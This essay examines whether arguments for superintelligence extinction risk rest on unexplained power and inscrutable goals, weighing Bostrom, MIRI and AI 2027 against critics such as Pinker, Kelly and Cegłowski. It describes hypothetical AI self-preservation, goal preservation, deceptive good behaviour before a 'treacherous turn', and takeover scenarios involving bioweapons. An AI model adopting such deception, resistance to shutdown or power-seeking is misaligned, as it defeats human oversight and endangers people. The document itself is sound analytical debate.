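# Do superintelligence risk arguments depend on unexplained power and inscrutable goals?

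## The risk argument and the two premises under dispute

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive fields, including scientific research and social skill. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces the worry about such systems to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Since the early 2000s, several philosophers and AI researchers have developed that remark into an argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the best-known version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

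Opinions of the argument differ widely. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary from a research project on the future of AI, calls much the same argument "suggestive but not watertight". Critics object that the argument assumes a machine with near-magical power and goals nobody can understand. Defenders reply that both follow from ordinary reasoning about capable systems that pursue objectives.

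### The argument in steps

The standard illustration is from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine has no malice towards people, who are simply in the way or made of useful material.

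Bostrom never set out the 2014 argument formally. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, and Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, have both reconstructed it, and their versions agree closely enough to combine:

1. The first superintelligence, because it is first, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead over every other agent to settle the future of intelligent life on Earth.
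2. Intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any ultimate goal, including the making of paperclips.
3. Most ultimate goals give an agent reason to acquire resources.
4. Human bodies are themselves a resource, and humans depend on many others (air, water, food) that a machine could put to different uses.
5. The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that end in human extinction.

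Step 1 is the power premise, the claim that a superintelligence could gain control over the human future against human opposition. Steps 2 to 4 make the case for the goal premise, the claim that such a system would probably pursue ends that would be disastrous for humans if achieved. The argument needs both premises, because people could simply unplug a paperclip maximiser that lacked power, and an all-powerful machine that cared about people might be welcome. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) make the same division in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, where they say that machines may become far better than humans at steering the future and may not share human values. The division also appears in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers that run from misaligned goals through resource-seeking to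 extinction, and 6 chains from 4 speakers that rest on the intelligence gap alone.

Bostrom's wording is more cautious than a numbered list suggests. In the passage that Danaher quotes, the first superintelligence "may" have the power to shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike human ones and "would likely" have reasons to seek resources, so that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". Yet the same chapter calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", a phrase that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) highlights. Saying that an outcome could easily happen is different from saying that it is the default, and the two claims need different amounts of evidence. Danaher, a sympathetic critic, thinks the whole debate needs clearer standards for calling something possible or probable.

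### Optimisers and their goals

An optimiser is a system that selects actions by their expected effect on some outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. MIRI describes the relevant behaviour as no more than persistently changing the world in ways that produce a specific long-term result.

Bostrom's steps assume that a superintelligence would be a fairly thorough optimiser. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes this assumption a separate step and doubts it. She describes a range of systems. The utility maximiser, at the top, always does whatever scores highest on a fixed measure of outcomes. No physical system can fully do this, because the calculation is intractable. Systems further down push towards an outcome in familiar circumstances and do little else. A machine that followed a huge list of "if X, then Y" rules might make paperclips all day,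 but it would never plan to buy a steel company, because no part of it searches for new ways to make more paperclips. How far up the range a system must be before its goals become dangerous is an empirical question. Grace counts this as a gap in the case, meaning that she does not know what fills it, though she allows that something might.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. The paperclip maximiser's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and its instrumental goals include getting steel and electricity and staying switched on.

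Häggström explains why a very intelligent paperclip maximiser might not change its goal. To decide whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard of "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always worse. He allows exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to smash the maximiser and every paperclip in reach unless it adopts the ecosystem goal, and offers a guarded heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it complies. The maximiser would then switch, because switching yields more paperclips. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine could not see past its narrow goal, Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. That seems right, but it is right by definition, and it leaves open whether anyone will ever build or train a system with such a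 rigid goal.

The claim in step 2 is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that an agent at nearly any level of intelligence could, in principle, have nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He pictures intelligence and goals as the two perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. There are exceptions at the edges. A very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis does not predict that a superintelligence's goals will clash with human goals, because the graph includes a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as well as the paperclip maximiser. Quillette (2024), in an outline of Bostrom's case, wrongly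 implies such a clash by glossing "orthogonal to" as "at variance with".

The goal premise is a claim about what would probably happen, but the orthogonality thesis supports only a possibility. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a system any particular goal. To argue that inhuman goals are likely, he adds that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. This is most plausible for goals that programmers write by hand. Developers now shape systems by training them, and only evidence about training can settle whether it tends to produce simple, inhuman goals.

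Instrumental convergence, the claim in step 3, is that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, preservation of one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. The paperclip maximiser would make fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it or rewrote its goal, and more if it were more intelligent and had better technology and more steel. Even a modest goal may not remove this tendency. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to check and recheck the count, as long as further checking didn't require giving up anything it valued.

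Summaries of Bostrom's resource claim tend to omit its conditions. The strongest version, in which an agent seeks unlimited resources, concerns a superintelligence that has mature technology and no serious rivals, and can expand easily. Agents without such technology "may often find it not cost-effective" to accumulate many resources, he writes, and the same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. The two premises are therefore not fully independent, because a maximiser's reason to take everything depends partly on its already being able to do so, which is the power premise.

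Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis and that the leading defences do not establish one. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the case for catastrophe requires, besides power-seeking, orthogonality and some reason to expect the pursuit of power to be ruinous for people, for instance that wiping them out or enslaving them is the surest way to keep power.

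### What "unexplained" could mean

The complaint that a superintelligence's power is unexplained can mean that nobody has given a mechanism for it. For example, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, summarizes the argument as the claim that superintelligent systems might decide to end human existence and that "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power to do so". This summary doesn't explain how the intelligence would lead to the power. Surveys have to be brief, but many people encounter the argument only in this form.

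It can also mean that there is a mechanism but too little evidence for it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the first superintelligence would be powerful because of its better planning and the technologies it could develop, including molecular manufacturing (machinery that builds products molecule by molecule) and weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". Even if it were confined to an isolated computer with a text interface, it might persuade its handlers to let it out. In a newer and more definite account, MIRI compares a superintelligence, at minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, making about two hundred years of scientific progress each week. Such a nation would win a conflict for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

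This is a mechanism, but MIRI acknowledges that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, so thinking ten thousand times faster does not produce technology ten thousand times faster. This conflicts with the figure of two hundred years a week, which assumes that it does. MIRI answers that clever designers find ways to need fewer tests, as the builders of space probes do through careful planning and simulation. No doubt they do, but the argument depends on how much time this would save in developing a new weapon or organism, and the analogy does not establish that.

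The remaining sense is that the details are unpredictable but the result is not. Someone who plays Stockfish, the strongest chess program, cannot predict which moves will beat him but can be quite sure he will lose. MIRI extends the comparison by treating the whole world as the board, and Bostrom makes the related point that one can predict which instrumental goals an agent will pursue without predicting the actions it will take. This kind of ignorance is not a flaw in an argument. However, confidence about Stockfish comes from fixed rules and an enormous record of games. An argument about superintelligence that leaves out the details needs another reason to be confident in the result, and the fact that details are always hard to foresee does not provide one.

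### What "inscrutable" could mean

"Inscrutable" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean that a goal is unknown at present, which is what MIRI emphasises when it says that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. On MIRI's account, engineers specify a learning procedure that adjusts a very large network, and nobody can tell from the network why it makes a given choice. MIRI thinks it hopeless to guess a future system's final goals, much as nobody could have guessed from the workings of evolution that humans would enjoy slapstick comedy.

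Neither Bostrom nor MIRI makes the stronger claim that the goal is unknowable in principle. Bostrom says that predicting a superintelligence's behaviour "need not be intractable", even if parts of its thinking are opaque to people. He suggests three bases for prediction: the goals its designers successfully gave it, the human brain it was copied from (if there was one), and the instrumental goals that nearly any agent would share. MIRI expects that it is possible in principle to build AI whose goals developers can shape reliably. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" scenario brings the argument closer to unknowability, because if an AI can behave well while it is weak and turn on its makers once it is strong enough, its good behaviour is poor evidence of good goals.

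The goal may also be inscrutable merely in the sense that it is unlike human goals. This is the only sense that fits the paperclip maximiser. A child could understand its goal, and Bostrom's description of such goals as "bizarre by our lights" is a remark about taste. Critics who cite the paperclip maximiser as a mind beyond comprehension have therefore picked a poor example. Their criticism has more force against MIRI's version of the argument, in which the final goal is both unknown and probably strange. MIRI bases its prediction of disaster on instrumental goals and the claim that most possible goals would be very bad for humans. Because that claim is about possible goals, it can support a forecast only with some account of which goals training produces.

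### A test for both premises

Much of the argument's persuasive force could come from the word "superintelligent", which is easy to hear as "able to do whatever the argument requires". To test this, a reader can replace the word with the specific abilities each step requires and check what support is left. A premise is unexplained if this replacement leaves a step with no support. The abilities must be ones that somebody could describe and look for separately from the outcome. "Able to defeat all human opposition" doesn't qualify because it only restates the power premise.

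One claim in the risk argument is that a superintelligence behind a text interface could talk its way out. More specifically, a system more persuasive than the best human persuaders could get its handlers to release it. People can measure persuasiveness, so this step doesn't depend on unexplained power. Its support is thin, however, and Bostrom himself calls the evidence he cites preliminary.

The power premise as a whole fares worse. AI Impacts has already done most of the rewriting by describing systems that can match any human at nearly every task and are well ahead at some of them. Its list of open questions shows what is still missing. Such systems should be compared with humans who have the latest technology, including other AI, and it is unclear how large the systems' advantage would be. Some tasks leave little room for improvement (no machine can beat competent play at noughts and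 crosses), and nobody knows how much room there is in the tasks that decide conflicts. Intelligence is also one of many things that help in gaining power, such as initial wealth, and the argument assumes that a lead in intelligence eventually outweighs a lead in the rest. AI Impacts says it does not know why this would be so.

Some steps involving the goal premise still hold when "superintelligent" is replaced with specific abilities, but others do not. "A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would acquire steel" becomes "a system that plans well, has paperclips as its only final goal and can easily get steel would acquire steel", which is still true. But no list of abilities supports the claim that a superintelligent system would probably have a final goal as indifferent to people as making paperclips, because according to the orthogonality thesis, ability does not determine the goal. Any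 support for that claim must come from how developers make the system.

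## What critics object to, and whether intelligence is one quantity

Replacing the word "superintelligent" with a list of abilities works only if someone can say what the abilities are and what it would mean to have far more of them, and some critics think nobody can. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked Bostrom's book in a conference talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), posted on his site Idle Words. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued against the risk case since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), including in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote a well-known forecast of AI catastrophe. Neil Chilson, in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*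 (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI present their case to the general public.

It is easy to read these writers as making a single complaint, but they make four:

- Intelligence is not one quantity, so there is no scale on which a machine could stand far above people.
- Thinking does not by itself give anyone power over the world.
- Proponents assume that the machine will have alien goals.
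- Nobody can test the argument.

Answering one of these objections does not answer the others. Someone who thinks intelligence is as measurable as weight may still doubt that a very large amount of it would be enough to defeat an army.

### Power, goals and testing

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that cells grow at their own pace, so a machine studying ageing would have to wait for experiments just as people do. Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would also have only talk to work with. Chilson argues more generally that markets, societies and ecosystems react to anyone who tries to steer them, and that for some complex systems no method of prediction is faster than watching what happens.

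The cat example is weaker than it looks, since most owners do get their cats to the vet, with a closed door and some food. Both early critics also concede some points. Kelly expects AI to speed up science considerably, and Cegłowski grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. They disagree with Bostrom about how much an AI could achieve with a given advantage in thinking.

Pinker's best-known point about goals concerns the paperclip maximiser. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on "Enlightenment Now"* (2019) reproduces an email in which he agrees that a machine designed only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, but says this is why no one would build it. He writes that engineers never pursue one purpose regardless of all others, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a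 programmer writing the goal by hand. It is much weaker against MIRI's version, in which developers train a system without knowing what goal will result, because they would have to train any safeguard into it by the same uncertain method.

Pinker also thinks that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, according to a summary of his letter by the Chinese technology site ITHome. Bostrom's argument doesn't need such a drive, because his paperclip maximiser takes control only to make more paperclips. ITHome also lists AI agents without adequate constraints among the dangers Pinker takes seriously, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Since a system needs constraints only if it might otherwise do something its users don't want, Pinker seems to accept a mild form of the goal premise while rejecting the step to extinction.

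Chilson objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as both predicting and steering the world, which he says makes any sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent before anyone has looked at how it works. But an economist can understand a market without directing it. Chilson is right that a definition cannot show what developers will build. He acknowledges that companies are now building systems that act, but his reassurance about them is doubtful. He writes that engineers use traditional, interpretable methods to build the parts that set goals and make plans, whereas in current agents the trained model itself usually generates the plan and selects the next action.

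Cegłowski expects complex minds to have complex motivations, so he thinks a real paperclip maximiser would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips. *Consciousness Still Matters*, published in The Hinternet, argues that much of the argument for superintelligence risk makes sense only if machines can really want things. Both claims are about what kinds of goals AI systems have, and evidence about trained systems is more useful for assessing them than analysing the word "intelligent".

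The charge that nobody can test the argument combines two complaints, one about experiments and the other about long chains of reasoning. In 2016, Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", completely inaccessible to experiment with current technology. That complaint could now be out of date. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker accuses people who worry about AI of starting from a couple of assumptions and then adding one dubious assumption after another.

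Doubt accumulates along a chain, but perhaps less than this complaint implies. Five independent steps that each have an 80% chance of being true have about a 33% chance of all being true. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) attributes to Alexander an estimate with about the same upper end, a one in five to one in three chance of human extinction by AI. A critic who finds every step merely probable has therefore not shown that the danger is negligible. The critic would have to find a step that is very unlikely, or many more steps.

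Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* also reports an objection from Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. For example, an AI researcher who expects a catastrophe to begin with an engineered virus is making a claim about virology. This seems a good reason to discount the exact probabilities they give, though it counts equally against an AI researcher who is confident that nothing will happen.

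### The step that proponents leave blank

Critics who say that the argument jumps from intelligence to victory can find support in Yudkowsky and Soares's own words. Lincoln Quirk quotes the main passages in his mostly favourable review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls, such as predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, from hard calls, such as where each of its molecules will be after ten minutes, which nobody can calculate. They consider it a "very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but "a hard call" exactly what angle it would take. Their best guess is that it would use "weird technology" that people had not thought possible.

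So the argument does not explain how being "far more intelligent" leads to winning, and they acknowledge this. They suggest several technologies that might make the difference, without committing to any. They make the same defence as MIRI does with Stockfish, that the result can be certain even though the details are not.

Physicists can confidently predict that the ice cube will melt because they know that the arrangements in which it has melted vastly outnumber the rest. Nobody has made even a rough count of the ways a conflict between people and a superintelligence could go. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could win, but he also notices that the comparison with physics suggests this outcome is as certain as a natural law.

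Quirk offers a better defence: there are many separate routes to victory and only one has to succeed, so a reader who finds one scenario implausible has not refuted the claim. This is correct if the routes are independent. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give about a 65% chance that at least one works. But if all ten require the machine to develop new technology quickly and without anyone stopping it, and this has a 20% chance, then the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 20%, however many routes one adds. Quirk describes the routes in the book as all technological, so they probably share such a requirement. In the passages he quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares support the idea that a machine could meet it mainly by comparison with past encounters between unequal technologies, such as the Aztecs facing guns.

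Some proponents do describe how superintelligence could lead to catastrophe. Pinker opens his November essay with the ending of *AI 2027*, the forecast that Alexander helped to write. An AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Experts could assess each of these steps, so "unexplained" is the wrong complaint here, but a story with so many details is almost certain to get some of them wrong. Quirk makes a similar remark about the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he thinks is easy to criticise and not essential to their case. The general argument is hard to refute partly because it leaves out the details that critics could check.

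In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport objects to an earlier step in the argument. He accuses proponents of a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that lets them skip explaining how anyone would build so capable a machine. In support, he says that the best coding models struggle to produce much more than simple demonstrations, which is no longer true. His demand for an explanation is still reasonable. Proponents mostly answer it by pointing to a trend, which is evidence that something will happen but doesn't explain how.

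Loose phrases from the industry give critics more to object to. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Common Dreams reported. It is unclear what quantity would be a thousand times larger, and IQ can't serve as the unit. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, with 100 as the average and usually 15 points to a standard deviation. Zero IQ does not mean zero intelligence, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70, and a score of 100,000, a thousand times the average, would be meaningless.

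Wang's number would make sense if it measured something specific. A system could work a thousand times faster than a person, run as a thousand copies, or make one mistake for every thousand a person makes. These advantages would help in different situations. Kelly uses the same figure, even though he says a few pages earlier that "smarter" has no single meaning. He writes that physicists "1,000 times smarter" than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

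Wang's phrase comes from a warning on social media, and no argument for extinction depends on it. Pinker, though, attributes an equally loose idea to the argument itself. In the passage of the open letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker describes a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Bostrom's definition requires only performance far above the best human's. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a machine that could win a conflict, which is a demanding condition but much weaker than omniscience.

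### "Smarter" without a single scale

Kelly makes the fullest case against a single scale of intelligence. He names eight animals, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and says no scientific evidence supports any ranking of them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. A calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic and useless for anything else. Kelly expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind, each strange and specialised.

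Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Cegłowski adds that without a definition of intelligence, nobody knows whether it can be maximised. Richard Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker under a title containing the phrase "magical potion", which mocks the idea that intelligence is a substance that does more the more one has of it. Hanania suggests that long public arguments about IQ have primed people to think of intelligence as something real that can be placed on a single scale across species and machines.

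Even if Kelly is right about the squirrel and the gorilla, "smarter than humans" can still be meaningful. Suppose each mind gets a separate score for each ability. Mind A is better than mind B without qualification if A scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one, a relation mathematicians call dominance. Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including the squirrel and the gorilla, because each beats the other at something. But it ranks some pairs clearly, without weighing remembering acorns against doing algebra. The definition of superintelligence, as far exceeding the best humans in virtually all cognitive fields, is very nearly a claim of dominance, so it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

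Alexander makes much the same point when he says that words like "bigger" are ambiguous in close cases and perfectly clear in extreme ones. He recalls *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size is not one quantity. Some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, a snake may be many feet long but only inches high, and a bubble has a large surface and almost no substance. The parody concludes that "larger than a human" is a confused idea, although a cruise ship is clearly larger than a human.

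The parody is a good answer to the "meaningless" objection, but it gives no reason to expect extreme intelligence. Shipbuilders can make a hull longer, wider and higher at the same time, but Kelly thinks minds are different because they face a trade-off familiar to engineers, in which a general-purpose design cannot beat specialised designs at their own specialities. He predicts that AI systems will exceed people on many dimensions, but that no single system will do everything better.

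This prediction has two problems. First, trade-offs are strict only when resources are fixed. With a given engine, a lorry that carries more goes more slowly, but a bigger engine can improve both load and speed. A skull limits a brain far more tightly than a building limits a computer. The second problem, which seems more serious, is that Kelly's engineering maxim compares machines with other machines, while the risk argument compares them with people. A general-purpose machine could be worse than the best specialised machine at every task and still be better than the best human at every task. An operator could also connect many specialised systems and send each problem to the right one, which is close to the "societies of mind" that Kelly describes.

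Kelly also objects that nothing physical is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit, and he asks why that limit could not be us. It could be for some abilities, but for others it could be far above us, as calculators show it is for arithmetic. Cegłowski is more careful on this point. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and nobody knows how to find out.

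### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

Kelly's prediction of narrow specialists can at least be tested, and language models have been a large source of evidence since 2017. Alexander relies on that evidence in his dispute with Pinker. On 20 September 2026, he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later, calling such debates a spectator sport and "not an epistemic tool", and set out his arguments in the open letter instead. Alexander replied in writing, and Pinker published a much longer answer on 23 November. Four days later, Michael Shermer and Pinker discussed the meaning of "superintelligence", among other topics, on Shermer's podcast (*AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, 2026).

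Alexander thinks his argument doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6, OpenAI's model of 2026, is more intelligent than GPT-3, its model of 2020, in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will pass human intelligence at some point. He says his argument requires "nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

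He also reminds Pinker of their earlier disagreements. In 2022 a group of scientists and writers argued by email about whether larger language models would overcome the failures of GPT-3. Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter were on the whole more impressed by its blunders. Marcus had noticed, for example, that it could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander says he predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed to a model that could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that AI would improve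 exponentially. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to ITHome.

This record counts against Pinker because his forecasts were connected to his theory. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated abilities, we would have little reason to expect one training method to improve arithmetic, translation and verse together, yet one did. The theory can survive in a weaker form, since a mechanism may be good at some problems and bad at others even if its successor is good at more of them. But this form doesn't imply that progress will stop below the human level.

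Pinker and Kelly both doubt that AI is improving exponentially, which raises a separate difficulty. Kelly says that AI systems are not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. Doubling makes sense for quantities with a true zero, such as speed or cost. If intelligence has no unit, nobody can claim or deny that it is doubling.

Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he sees "no compelling argument" for putting the ceiling at any particular place, such as just below human level. That seems right, but for the same reason no one can put the ceiling far above human level either. His extrapolation gives a reason to expect machines that are better than people, but not necessarily by enough to overcome human opposition, which the power premise requires.

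### What a common factor measures

Alexander's remaining evidence is statistical. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called *g*, the general factor behind IQ tests. He reports that researchers have found similar patterns among rats and across species of primates and birds, and that the differences between species may be explained by something as simple as the number of neurons. For AI, he cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which he says found that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar and trivia to software engineering. He also says that the research group Epoch has built something similar into its Capabilities Index, which he describes as a sort of IQ for AI.

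Statisticians usually calculate such a factor from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each test. They rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Then they look for one number per model that reproduces as much of the table as possible. The score of model *i* on test *j* becomes

*x*<sub>ij</sub> = *λ*<sub>j</sub> *g*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *g*<sub>i</sub> is the model's general score, *λ*<sub>j</sub> is the correlation between the test and the general score, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is the part that the general score does not explain. If *g* also has a variance of 1, the factor explains a share *λ*<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup> of the variance on test *j*, and the average of these shares across tests is the share for the whole table. A share of 80% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.9, which is very high.

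Alexander applies the 80% figure to "any benchmark". If it is an ordinary average, some benchmarks could be exceptions. Nine benchmarks at 88% and one at 8% average 80%, and the general score would be almost useless for the tenth. Even so, a figure near 80% would be strong evidence against Kelly's view that being good at one thing means being worse at others, because models that are good at one benchmark would mostly be good at the rest.

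A common factor would not be evidence about how far intelligence can go, because the rescaling removes that information at the start. The worst model in the table might answer 50% of the questions on every test and the best 52%, with the others spread between them. If the gaps were stretched so that the worst answered 10% and the best 90%, and the others kept their relative places, every correlation would stay the same, and so would the 80%. A common factor is therefore equally consistent with a narrow range of ability and a vast one, and it gives no estimate of how far above people a future model could be.

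A common factor doesn't have to be a single ability. If you measured the height, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size of a hundred children between the ages of four and sixteen, all four would rise together, and one factor, age, would explain most of the variance. Vocabulary and shoe size would still be different things. The trend also couldn't be extrapolated far beyond the ages measured, since extending the line for height would predict that people are nearly four metres tall at fifty.

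AI models differ in a comparable way, because newer ones have generally had more computing power and more data. Alexander may not object to the comparison, since he thinks a model's intelligence is a function of its size and training data, much as an animal's may be a function of its neurons. This is good enough for predicting the next model, because more of these inputs should raise most of the scores, but it doesn't show where growth would stop.

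The choice of tests also matters. The list includes grammar, trivia and programming because people can write questions about them and mark the answers. It leaves out skills such as keeping a conspiracy secret for a year or keeping an army loyal. A general score predicts these skills only if they correlate with performance on the tests, which would need separate evidence. Alexander says that the same models are also better at "fuzzy" skills such as situational awareness, agency and long projects. This is plausible, and these skills are more relevant to power than trivia is, but he gives no figure for the improvement.

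Even a perfect measure of general ability would leave out the resources needed to use it. The oldest evidence for *g* comes from humans, and a high score does not by itself give a person power. Cegłowski writes that the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. He adds that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again, because their skill depends on a whole civilisation of suppliers and tools. These are anecdotes, and the differences between people may be tiny compared with the difference Bostrom has in mind. But they illustrate AI Impacts' point that intelligence is only one of the things that help in gaining power, and correlations between test scores don't measure the others.

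The remaining 20% may also matter more in a conflict than on a list of test results, because a plan with many steps can fail at the step its planner does worst. Alexander replies that AI systems are currently "spiky", ahead of people at many things and behind at others, but that if they keep improving they should eventually pass people even at the things they are relatively bad at. That follows if every ability that matters keeps improving and none levels off below the human level. Such improvement looks likely for skills that developers can test millions of times and score automatically, but it is much harder to predict for skills where a single trial takes months and involves other people, such as running a campaign or negotiating an alliance.

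## Theory: how far thinking alone can produce power

A machine that surpassed people at everything, including campaigns and alliances, would still have to turn those abilities into control over the world. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, proponents usually argue that a superintelligence could do this because it would plan better, think faster and remember more than people, so it could probably anticipate and counter any attempt to stop it. Critics reply that some things are impossible to anticipate or work out, however intelligent one is.

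### Limits on foresight, calculation and knowledge

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. The weather is the usual example. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Over ten days it doubles five times, growing 32-fold, so forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy requires starting errors 32 times smaller. Starting errors a million times smaller would extend the forecast by only about forty days. Most of that improvement has to come from better measurements of the air and the sea, which thinking alone can't supply.

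Chaos limits forecasting more than it limits control. A driver can't predict the traffic an hour ahead, but she usually gets home because she keeps watching the road and correcting her course. A plan that allows for surprises needs much less foresight than one that depends on an exact sequence of events. Chaos also affects everyone, so a better forecaster can still have an advantage. A general who can forecast the weather nine days ahead has an advantage over one who can forecast it seven days ahead, though neither can forecast next month's weather.

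Computation has limits of a similar kind. For some problems, the best known methods for finding an exact answer take exponentially longer as the problem grows. If every extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is roughly like this in the worst case. But quick methods usually find a fairly short route, which is all a delivery company needs. The limit would protect people only if a machine had to solve such a problem exactly to defeat them, and it is hard to think of a conflict where that would be true.

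The need for experiments is a more serious obstacle. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would take less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, says this is hard to reconcile with earlier chapters, where they argue that evolution is too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict its specific results. If living things are that complex, the reviewer says, even a superintelligence would have to check its designs by experiment, which is slow and error-prone.

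The book's two claims are not strictly inconsistent, because predicting what evolution will produce is a different task from designing something that works. An engineer can design a bridge without knowing where the river will run in a thousand years. Engineers also make their task easier by choosing parts they understand. But nobody yet understands the parts of a new organism that well, and a week is little time to test anything that has to grow.

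Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* reproduces an argument between two podcasters, Vaden and Ben. Like Kelly, Vaden argues that a superfast AI would have to wait for experiments, and he uses the unsolved question of why people sleep as an example. He concludes that the AI would be little better off than a person with a supercomputer. Ben agrees that experiments are the ultimate bottleneck but denies that this makes the two equal, because people still do most of their creative thinking at the speed of the brain. The blog's author largely sides with Ben, because an AI that had read every book could do a lot of useful thinking before it needed another experiment. This is probably right for some questions, but the evidence needed to settle others, such as why people sleep, may not be in any book.

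### Bostrom's growth relation

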